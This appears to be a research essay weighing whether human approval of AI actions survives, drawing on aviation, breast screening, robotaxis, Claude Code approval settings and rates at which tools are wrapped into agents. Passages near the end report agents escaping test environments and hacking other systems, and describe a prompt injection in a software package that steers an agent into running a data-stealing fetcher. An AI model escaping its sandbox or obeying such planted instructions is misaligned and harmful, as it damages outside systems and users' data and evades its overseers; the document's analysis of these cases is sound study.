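For someone who is right 81% of the time, this threshold is 50% if the AI is equally accurate, 68% if the AI is right 90% of the time and 96% if it is right 99% of the time. The threshold is higher if the two tend to make the same mistakes. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same will therefore eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

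Experiments with newer AI have had similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect studies of generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The confidence interval for this loss overlaps with the one in the earlier analysis, so it is unclear whether the loss has grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show whether it helps. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, and they checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

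Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most researchers never tested what would happen without the person. The experiments also measured average performance, which can hide the value of preventing rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop wrongly rejects 3 good releases in 100, at a cost of $50 each, and stops one $50,000 mistake in every 1,000 releases. The reviewer makes 30 wrong decisions for each disaster prevented, which would be a reason to dismiss them if only accuracy mattered. But they are worth keeping financially, because they save an average of $50 per release and cost $21.50, including $20 for their time.

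### Removing one of two people

Airlines and breast-screening programmes often use two people where one could do the job. Recent disputes in both fields have mostly been about whether the second person is needed.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires US airlines to have at least two pilots in every cockpit, and European rules require the same for large commercial aeroplanes. By early 2023, Airbus and Dassault had asked the European regulator to allow one pilot at the controls during cruise, with two for take-off and landing. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reported that the regulator was considering allowing this as early as 2027. In January 2025 the regulator moved its target to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

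The regulator, EASA, had also commissioned a study of the proposal, using workshops, surveys and flight simulators. The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two. That is weaker than evidence of harm. Four of the study's five main reasons concern the physical limits of a pilot left alone: sudden illness, fatigue, grogginess after sleep and the need for breaks. The fifth, the loss of cross-checks, concerns judgment. The study is therefore good evidence that a lone human pilot needs a partner, but little evidence about whether a sufficiently reliable machine would need a human.

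*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* questions whether pilots make flying safer, because human error now causes most airline accidents. But accident records omit most of the flights on which a pilot corrected the automation and landed normally. To estimate the pilot's net value, researchers would have to count those flights too.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers smaller crews. Karnofsky proposed a similar approach for AI tools, in which people would review every step until the record justified dropping some reviews. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes a campaign by pilots and other aviation workers against smaller crews. Their jobs, as well as passengers' safety, depend on the outcome, so if the two-pilot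 rule survives, that alone does not show that the second pilot is worth the cost.

Breast screening has better evidence because researchers could run a randomised trial. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the AI's marks. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that this approach found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2026) that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 with double reading.

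For most of these women, then, the second radiologist was not worth keeping once the AI was available. The trial did not test whether the first radiologist was worth keeping, because a radiologist still read every image.

### Removing the last person

European regulators have begun to let AI replace that last reader in easy cases. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vara received certification for software that reports normal breast screens in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. US regulators have moved more cautiously with chest X-rays. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a system that writes preliminary reports, but the designation speeds up the FDA's review and does not authorise sales.

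A certificate allows clinics to drop the radiologist but does not require them to. Suppose the software was reliable and no rule prevented clinics from using it alone. If most clinics in those countries still had a radiologist read every normal screen two years later, that would be evidence that they value having a radiologist do the reading. Observers would first have to check whether insurers or national screening programmes still required one.

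In driving, tools and agents now operate on the same streets. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a person watches and remains responsible. A robotaxi has no one on board who is responsible for driving, although Waymo's remote staff can advise its cars on request. Waymo already runs a large service without human drivers, even though driving errors can be fatal.

Labor costs explain much of this. Supervising a car takes as long as driving it, so a taxi company that keeps a supervising driver saves no wages. If a driver costs $25 an hour and completes two trips in that time, the driver adds $12.50 to the cost of each trip. An airline that pays a second pilot $200 an hour and carries 150 passengers spends about $1.33 per passenger for each hour of flight. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why taxi companies fought for permission to remove the driver while airline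 passengers barely notice the price of a second pilot.

Leaving a person in charge does not always protect the manufacturer either. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had looked away to find his phone. If courts often treat human supervision as a weak defence, companies will have less reason to pay for it, or more reason to make sure the supervisor is paying attention.

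### Conditions under which restraint has lasted

The table compares the fields on four conditions that writers commonly expect to protect human decisions.

| Field | Are errors costly? | Is a professional personally answerable? | Is there time to wait? | Can a person check cheaply? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chess | No | No | Usually | No, once the program is far stronger | People moved to preparing openings |
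| High-speed trading | Yes | Rarely for a single order | No | No | Automatic limits replaced approval |
| Airline cockpits | Yes | Yes | Usually, in cruise | Often, with a second pilot already there | Two pilots remain, by law |
| Breast screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly, at one image set at a time | One reader remains in most cases |
| Driving | Yes | The driver, but not in a robotaxi | No | No, because watching takes as long as driving | Both forms are growing or in wide use |

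Fields where a human must decide seem to differ from the others more in how long a decision can wait than in how serious an error can be, since errors in trading and driving can be serious too. When a decision can't wait, people either leave it to the machine or have to watch continuously, which is expensive and hard to do well.

A professional's liability keeps a human approval step in place only while the liability stays with that person. Waymo moved liability from the driver to the company by operating the cars itself and taking responsibility for them. A hospital or software firm could also accept responsibility for an AI's decisions, and might if insuring them cost less than paying people to approve them.

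Easy checking can also remove the need for a human checker. If a person can check an answer quickly by following fixed steps, a program can often do it faster, as automated tests do for code. Human approval steps are most likely to last where a person can judge the answer quickly using something the software lacks, such as knowledge of what a client wants.

These patterns fit the hypothesis that limiting AI agency costs little in some fields. But they come from five well-known cases, and it is fairly easy to make four conditions fit five cases. A better test would apply the conditions to fields nobody has yet examined, such as insurance claims or legal contracts, and predict which approval steps will disappear first.

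### Separating the rule from the value of the human

Where the rules on approval differ between places or change over time, researchers can ask whether people keep human approval when it is optional, and whether results get worse where they drop it. The answers can differ, since firms sometimes drop a useful safeguard to save money or keep a useless one out of habit.

US charter flights offer a sharp comparison. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* requires a second pilot in aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. In smaller ones, another US rule lets approved operators use an autopilot instead. Aircraft with nine and ten seats are much alike, so researchers could count how many nine-seat operators carry a second pilot voluntarily, and compare accidents per flight hour above and below the cutoff. They should also look for operators who removed a seat to avoid the rule. An unusually large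 number of nine-seat aircraft would spoil the accident comparison, because cost-cutting operators would be concentrated in that group. But it would also show that these operators valued the tenth seat at less than a second pilot's pay.

A rule change in September 2026 allows a comparison over time. For more than 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, although the jets' certificates require two pilots. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), it granted the first exemption in 1984 because doing so would lower costs, give operators more flexibility and produce data for future rules. Some pilots and owners preferred to fly without a second pilot once it was legal, even though a mistake could kill them.

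The regulator ended the exemptions after finding incomplete records, improper training and falsified checks. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 had lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Some flights had no valid exemption. The regulator found that a Citation that crashed in Statesville, North Carolina, in December 2025 had no qualified second pilot aboard, though investigators have not determined the cause of the crash. These findings are modest evidence for the hypothesis that people get round even a binding rule, at least where the regulator cannot easily see who is in the cockpit.

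Over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessna jets designed for one pilot. Because both groups had one pilot, the comparison offers some evidence about the aircraft and the pilots' training but doesn't measure the value of a second pilot. The FAA also calculated the rates per aircraft rather than per flight hour. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours a year, the two groups' hourly rates would be about the same. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two industry groups have questioned the decision and asked for the underlying data.

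The new rule makes a better study possible. Researchers can compare accidents per flight hour in the affected jets before and after the rule takes effect, then subtract the change over the same period in similar jets that one pilot may still fly. This removes the effects of weather, fuel prices and better navigation equipment, provided they affect both groups equally. Accidents are rare, so the study could take a decade.

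Resale prices would give an earlier estimate of the cost. If the affected jets lose $150,000 in value relative to the comparison group, buyers expect the second pilot to cost them about that much in wages and inconvenience over the life of the aircraft. The estimate will be too low if buyers expect the regulator to relax the rule, and they have some reason to. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the head of the regulator has said extra training and aircraft modifications could warrant consideration.

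When a government introduces or removes a required approval step for AI, researchers could compare firms just above and below the rule's threshold, or the same firms before and after the change. They would need records of how people worked before the change, which are often impossible to reconstruct later.

### What it costs to leave agents unrestrained

So far, this comparison has mostly covered what firms lose by keeping people in charge. It should also include the money they can lose by removing them.

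In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

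The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict its access to the market. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But the law may not apply to this case. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests of unreleased systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

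Few laws deal with such failures directly. Perez examined 40 instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties to stop AI systems in only seven. Governments may instead use powers meant for other purposes, which makes the cost hard to predict. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, after someone demonstrated a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored worldwide access only on 1 July. The dispute was about misuse rather than autonomy, but it shows that a weak safeguard can cost a company almost three weeks of sales.

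Insurers will probably eventually price these risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. That was six months before the break-in, so the incident cannot explain them, and they apply to chat assistants as well as agents. A much better sign would be an insurer charging the same firm less for the same work when the firm keeps an approval step. Purchasing contracts could provide similar evidence if buyers began to demand approval steps that no law required, or paid extra for them.

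Incidents alone are weak evidence about whether restraint is viable, because both sides expect them. Even someone who thinks restraint is viable would expect a few developers to run agents with too few limits, though far fewer than someone who thinks it isn't. If a serious incident by the end of 2026 had a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 0.95 on the second, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06 in favour of the view that restraint is not viable. So an alarming event can be very weak evidence that people will stop using agents, and may even be slight evidence that they won't. The July break-in also happened during a test with reduced safeguards, so no customer was choosing between a restrained product and an unrestrained one.

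The robotaxi business shows how differently firms can fare after a failure. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis and turned to driver assistance for private cars, retreating from an agent to a tool. But Waymo, which had the same state regulators and used many of the same streets, kept expanding. An observer who followed only one of the two companies would have concluded either that accidents make driverless cars uneconomic or that they hardly matter.

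Firms' behaviour after the California lawsuit will be more informative than the incident itself. If OpenAI alone adds approval steps, it may be preparing its defence in court. If its competitors add them too, and keep them after the case ends, the threat of liability may be acting as a rule for the whole industry. That would support the hypothesis that firms can afford restraint when all of them must exercise it, but it would not show that restraint costs little enough for them to choose it without that threat.

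## Estimating how often restrained systems are turned into agents

Even if a developer keeps every approval step in its own product, customers can bypass them by wrapping the product in a scaffold that carries out its proposals. The wrapping rate is the share of systems released as tools that people wrap in this way within a stated time and to a stated extent. Branwen called the use of tools a highly unstable equilibrium, and this rate would measure how unstable it is.

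People in the debate use "tools becoming agents" to mean at least four different events. These need to be counted separately, because some happen far more often than others.

| Event | Who has to act | What an observer would count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wraps the system | One programmer | Whether any working scaffold exists |
| The developer wraps it | The company that offers it | Official versions that can act |
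| Agents account for much of its use | Many customers | Share of computation, requests or jobs |
| Users loosen its approval steps | Users, or whoever sets the default | Share of sessions in which nobody approves actions |

### Why a single wrapper proves little

Suppose 300 developers have access to a tool and each independently has a 1% chance of trying to turn it into an agent. On average only three will try, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Critics of restraint would be almost certain that someone would try, and a defender who accepts the 1% figure should expect it with 95% probability. Observing at least one attempt therefore favors the critics by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, which is very weak evidence.

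Trying to turn a restrained system into an agent also takes very little effort. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, described a 24-line program that takes a goal, prompts a model for the next command, runs it and repeats. Its only safeguard is a three-second pause in which the user can stop it.

The effort has probably fallen since, because agents now help to write such code. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 published connectors, small functions that let an agent read from other software or make changes in it. The share of new connector packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026.

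### Choosing the systems and counting them

Investigators should draw systems at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every model on sale in a large AI marketplace on a given day, before looking up what happened to any of them. If they choose systems from memory, they will mostly choose ones that became famous agents.

A list of agents can't be used to estimate how often restrained systems are turned into agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents in detail and includes no other systems, so a wrapping rate calculated from it would be 100% regardless of how many tools were never turned into agents.

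The index is more useful for defining what counts as an agent. To qualify, a system had to be able to make at least three calls to other software without step-by-step instructions, choose which software to use, and have permission to change things on a computer. An assistant that only searches the web does not qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists several rival scales, including one that ranks systems by the range of tasks they automate and another that ranks them by what the user still does. Any reasonable scale will work if the investigators choose it before they start counting.

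Investigators also need to record how much autonomy a scaffold adds, since it can keep the approval steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the scaffold's code for impact and oversight without running the agent. Investigators could then report separate rates for systems that can act at all and systems that can act without anyone's approval. A single product can require approval in some cases but not others. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

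Finally, the investigators should watch every system for the same length of time, such as one year from its release. Suppose they draw 20 systems and find that people wrapped 18 of them within the year. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the count, and has the same effect as adding one imaginary wrapped system and one unwrapped one. The estimate is then

(18 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 19/22, or 86%

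with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. The counts are invented, and the interval assumes that the 20 cases are independent. Real cases often aren't. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If the 20 systems were really ten pairs, and both members of each pair always had the same fate, the count would amount to nine out of ten. The estimate would barely move, to 83%, but the interval would widen to between 59% and 98%.

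### Correcting for fame and for short observation

When no complete list exists, investigators have to work from known cases. Suppose a wrapped system is three times as likely as an unwrapped one to get onto their list, because agents get more news coverage. They should count each unwrapped system three times. Odds of 19 to 3 become 19 to 9, and the estimate falls from 86% to 68%. If wrapped systems were nine times as likely to be listed, the estimate would be 41%. To measure the bias, the investigators could take one month with a full catalogue and check which of its systems they would have listed from memory.

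Recent releases bias the count in the other direction, because people have had less time to wrap them. In another invented sample, investigators have watched 12 systems for a year and eight for only six months. People wrapped half of each group in the first six months, and half of the six remaining older systems in the next six. A simple count gives 13 out of 20, or 65%. But half the systems remained tools through the first six months, and half of those watched for longer remained tools through the next six. An estimated quarter would therefore still be tools after a year, which makes the one-year rate 75%. Medical researchers use the same method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, for patients who join a trial late.

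Counting the recent systems that people have already wrapped, but dropping the rest as too new to judge, makes the estimate too high. In this example it would give 13 out of 16, or 81%. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people will wrap new systems at the same rate as older ones. If scaffolds are getting easier to write, 75% is too low for the newest systems.

### Checking the famous cases

The cases people usually cite are not a random sample, so we cannot estimate a rate from them. They do show that the rate depends heavily on the definition used.

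| System | Released as a tool | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | By December, an outsider had published a program that turned requests into commands | Someone connected it to a command line, which falls short of making an agent |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | By mid-April, people were discussing Auto-GPT | An outsider wrapped it within about a month |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 2022 | Their developers later added the ability to act | The developer wrapped it, on a date that depends on which features count |
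| Cursor's autocomplete | Before 2025 | By early 2026, Cursor's agent had twice as many users | Nobody needed to wrap it, but most users moved on |
| Open-weight models | Various dates | Customers ran agents on them in 2025 and 2026 | People wrapped some of them, but the group total gives no rate |

OpenAI (2020) released GPT-3 to selected customers on 11 June through an interface it described as "text in, text out". The company reviewed each application before launch and said that keeping a human in the loop was one way to make applications safer. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that examples for the interface already included turning plain English into commands for Bash, a program that runs the commands a user types.

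A list on Lib.rs, a catalogue of programming packages, dates an outsider's version, gptsh, to 27 December 2020. It had 99 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and received its last update in January 2022. Hackaday's *AI Makes Linux Do What You Mean, Not What You Say* (2021) expresses alarm that a similar program suggested which hard drive to format, though the program waited for the user to confirm. So people did connect GPT-3 to a command line in 2020, but they built something closer to a translator than to an agent.

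OpenAI soon moved further toward action with Codex, a model for writing code. The company noted when it introduced Codex that GPT-3 could affect the world only through the mind of its reader, whereas Codex let people command any software that accepts instructions from other programs.

Auto-GPT is a clear case of an outsider building an agent. A commenter under *On AutoGPT*, a post on LessWrong, corrected a claim that its creator was a venture capitalist who did not code. The creator was Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, and the venture capitalist, Yohei Nakajima, had made a separate agent called BabyAGI. A post discussing Auto-GPT, which links to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, is dated 12 April 2023, 29 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another commenter reported that the task people most often gave Auto-GPT in trials was to make paperclips, a standing joke about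 dangerous AI. Early agents of this sort are evidence of curiosity more than of demand.

Outsiders can connect AI systems to new tools well before developers do. According to Stein, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar connector for agents on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added an official one to its chat assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. An investigator who counted only official products would have dated agents' access to Google Calendar four to eight months late.

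### Systems that stayed tools

Unwrapped systems, those that haven't been turned into agents, are harder to find because nobody announces that a tool hasn't changed. Cursor's autocomplete is one example. Truell writes in *The third era of AI software development* that in March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user, and that by early 2026 it had two agent users for every autocomplete user. A count based only on wrapping would treat the autocomplete as a success for restraint, even though most Cursor users no longer use it. Investigators therefore need to record whether an unwrapped tool still has users, or they will mistake abandoned tools for stable ones.

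The software from the Swedish breast-screening trial is a better example for defenders of restraint, because it was useful while still leaving at least one radiologist to read the scans. But medicine is regulated, and Vara's European certificate shows that this kind of tool can work without a human reader once a regulator agrees.

More unwrapped systems probably exist outside software. Stein found that software work accounted for 67% of published connectors and 90% of downloads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.

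Investigators could look in those fields, but an internet search would not be enough. Stein's data cover public connectors, and a bank that wraps a credit-scoring model has no reason to publish the code. Until the bank explains how it uses the model, investigators who find no wrapper can't conclude that the model was never wrapped.

Scientific predictors are also hard to classify. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a tool when a biologist reads its prediction, but it becomes part of an agent when a research agent sends it a sequence and uses the prediction to choose the next experiment. Both can happen on the same day without any change to AlphaFold, so the share of predictions that go to agents would be more informative than a yes or no on whether it has been turned into an agent.

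### When agents account for most of the use

The best available record of such shares comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to more than 400 AI models. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It counts a response as agentic if the response ends with a call to other software, for example to run code or read a file. The column for other tokens is the difference between the paper's totals.

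| Month | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Other tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 1.82 | 19.60 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 5.60 | 20.41 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 49.19 | 42.04 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 371.10 | 112.16 | 76.8% |

Critics of restraint can fairly cite the last column, because agents went from a small minority of this market to three quarters of it in a year. Agent use grew about 200-fold, but other use also grew almost sixfold, so customers as a whole did not give up the older kind of use.

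Token counts also overstate how often people use agents. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent tasks and coding together used 66.5% of tokens. The average agent request used 48,282 tokens and the average coding request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else. Dividing each group's tokens by its average per request shows that agent tasks and coding made up only about 26% of requests. Their share of jobs is probably even lower, because an agent can make dozens of requests to finish one job.

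OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use, so its customers may not be typical. Its records also don't distinguish a request to read a file from a request to delete one. Stein separates the two and found that connectors that can change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, these figures are based on downloads, so they don't show whether anyone ran the connectors afterwards.

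A test based on such shares should require several months above the threshold. The agentic share on OpenRouter jumped to 15.4% in May 2025, then fell back to 8.5% in June. A test that required only one month above 15% would have been met seven months before the share passed 15% for good.

Borri and colleagues also tracked open-weight models, which anyone can download, separately from closed ones. Weekly growth rates of agentic use in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.04, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the other. Developers of closed models can review their customers' applications, as OpenAI did in 2020, but developers of open-weight models lose that control once people have downloaded the weights.

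### How users of Claude Code loosened its approvals

Claude Code was never a pure tool, but until August 2026 it asked for approval by default before acting. Its users' settings therefore show how often people drop an approval step when they are free to. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

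The two groups contain different people, so what looks like a habit that grows with experience may have another cause. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more freedom from the start. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time.

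Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also have been giving it harder jobs that needed more correction, but under either explanation they were still supervising it.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the approval prompts bypassed. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The 25% figure is not directly comparable with the February figures, because it covers all sessions instead of comparing users by experience.

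On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers could still choose at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

In August, Anthropic made looser approval the default, so users now have to change a setting to keep manual approval. The share of sessions without human approval should therefore have jumped that month even if no user's opinion changed, and a single trend line through the whole year would make Anthropic's decision look like a change in users' habits. It would help to know how many people switch manual approval back on. A large number would show that those people value approving actions themselves, but a small number would be only weak evidence that other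 users don't, because people tend to leave defaults alone.

### Is an automatic check still a restraint?

Whether the new default weakens restraint depends on what it replaces. A check would add a restraint to the quarter of sessions that began with prompts bypassed, which had none. The change does not reach all of those sessions, because users who had set a different default keep it. Users who do switch also lose their most permissive rules while the check is on, because Anthropic suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

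For users who did answer the prompts, part of the evidence in favor of the automatic check comes from the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Unlike the testers, these users were doing real work, but they chose which mode to use, a model graded the sessions, and the rates apply only to flagged sessions.

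In August 2026, Willison agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he described an attack that he thought no such check could stop. The instructions in a software package direct the agent to fetch some model files before running the package's tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and was inclined to run agents where they could not reach anything harmful.

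Average miss rates also don't capture the risk of shared blind spots. Careless reviewers miss different things, but when everyone relies on one check, an attacker who finds a gap in it can use that gap against all of them until Anthropic closes it.

People who stop approving an agent's commands may still decide what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These sessions predate the new default, and the study excluded sessions that ran without a person present, which were a substantial share of activity.

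Replacing a person with an automatic check therefore seems to block dangerous commands better, but the user can no longer refuse an action for reasons the check doesn't cover. A study of loosened approvals should count automatic checks separately, because counting them as unrestrained would exaggerate how much restraint people have abandoned, and counting them as approval would hide the fact that nobody was asked.

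### What a high wrapping rate would show

How strongly a high rate favours one side depends on what each side predicted. Suppose critics of restraint expect people to wrap 90% of tools as agents within a year, and defenders expect 60%. A count of 18 out of 20 favours the critics by a factor of 1.5¹⁸ × 0.25², or about 92. If the 20 systems are really ten pairs, with both systems in each pair sharing the same outcome, the factor is 1.5⁹ × 0.25, or 9.6, just short of the 10 needed for a decisive observation. But a defender might reasonably predict 85%, because a scaffold can keep its approval steps. The same count would then favour the critics by a factor of only 1.2, even with 20 independent cases.

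Defenders of limits on agency who think restraint costs little in some fields should predict how often people in each field will turn restrained systems into agents that act without approval. Evidence that programmers drop approvals would hardly weaken their case, but the same evidence about accountants who file tax returns would. A high rate would also be weak evidence about whether a shared rule could last, since most of these conversions so far happened where no law forbade them.

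A high rate also would not show that the wrapped models have goals. Scientist AI keeps its predictor separate from the scaffold that acts, so the whole system could run experiments while the predictor only estimated probabilities. That separation protects people only if the scaffold has good rules, and the 24-line program's only rule is a three-second pause. Someone could wrap an honest predictor just as crudely, by asking it which command would most probably achieve a goal and then running that command. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would pursue whatever goal its user typed in. An investigator who finds a wrapped predictor should therefore read the scaffold to see which actions it blocks.

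## Writing predictions in advance and scoring them

A high wrapping rate is strong evidence only if the two sides predicted different rates, so they have to make their predictions before the count. People have been forecasting the future of tools and agents since 2011, but most of their forecasts leave out too much to be scored.

### The record up to December 2026

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI means AI with very general abilities. He gave no date, threshold or probability. If he meant that developers could offer advanced models in a form that only answers questions, chat assistants show he was right. If he meant that people would mostly use them that way, the result depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or requests. On the OpenRouter marketplace, agents account for most of the tokens but only about a quarter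 of the requests.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that rival teams would build agents to gain power faster. He replied that this would call for security measures, not for the Singularity Institute's research, so even a world full of agents would not have refuted his argument. He did give a number elsewhere in the essay, putting the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on a vastly superhuman AI that it and 100 expert reviewers believed to be safe. That forecast can't be scored either unless someone switches on such an AI.

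In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen expects agents to "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse". Programming has moved in that direction so far. But Branwen gave no date, measure or probability, and didn't define "considerably worse". Wherever people still use a tool, a critic of limits on agency can suppose that the agents in that field are not yet good enough. The essay deserves some credit, but we can't tell how much, because Branwen could have written the same sentence with 55% or 99% confidence.

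Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful task, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. If they did, he thought there was an 80% probability of strong incentives to build them, so the probability of both is 52%.

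Other people's figures for the incentives were mostly similar. Eleven outside reviewers of the report gave estimates ranging from 20% to 90%, with a median of 80%. The reviewer at 20% had also asked for a clearer account of what planning meant, so part of that gap may come from how the reviewer understood the term. Carlsmith later described a larger exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, first answered alone, then argued as a team and updated their answers in May 2023. They agreed with Carlsmith that agents would probably be in demand, but thought catastrophe less likely. Their median was 90% for the incentives, higher than his, and 1% for the catastrophe his report is about, against his 5%.

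Nobody can score these figures soon, because the deadline is 2070. Carlsmith thought his premises too imprecise for real forecasting. He also used "incentives" very broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables happen to be flammable, there are incentives in his sense to build flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. A judge could therefore rule his premise true even if no customer had ever preferred an AI agent.

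We can also infer little about restraint from the premise. Carlsmith describes a company that gets its strategy from several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical. Together they plan like an agent, but people could do some of the work, including the oversight. Demand for such a combination could be strong even if approval steps were cheap.

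In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. The forecast has a threshold and a date, with almost 13 months left to run, but Gartner's announcement does not define a project or a cancellation. Hale's report that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects can't settle the forecast, because it counts firms rather than projects. If 100 firms ran ten projects each and 55 firms each dropped one, 55% of the firms would have abandoned a project, but only 5.5% of the projects would have ended.

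Replacements are another difficulty, because a firm that swaps a vendor-built agentic system for an agent of its own has cancelled a project without giving up agents. Gartner now also expects that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will give up agentic systems that a vendor's own engineers built for them, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report.

Another Gartner forecast comes due first. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise software applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Two months earlier, the firm had expected 33% to include agentic AI by 2028. Either Gartner brought its expectations forward by more than a year in those two months, or it counted agents differently in the two forecasts. Anyone scoring the August forecast on 31 December 2026 will need to know which explanation is right.

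### What a prediction needs before anyone can score it

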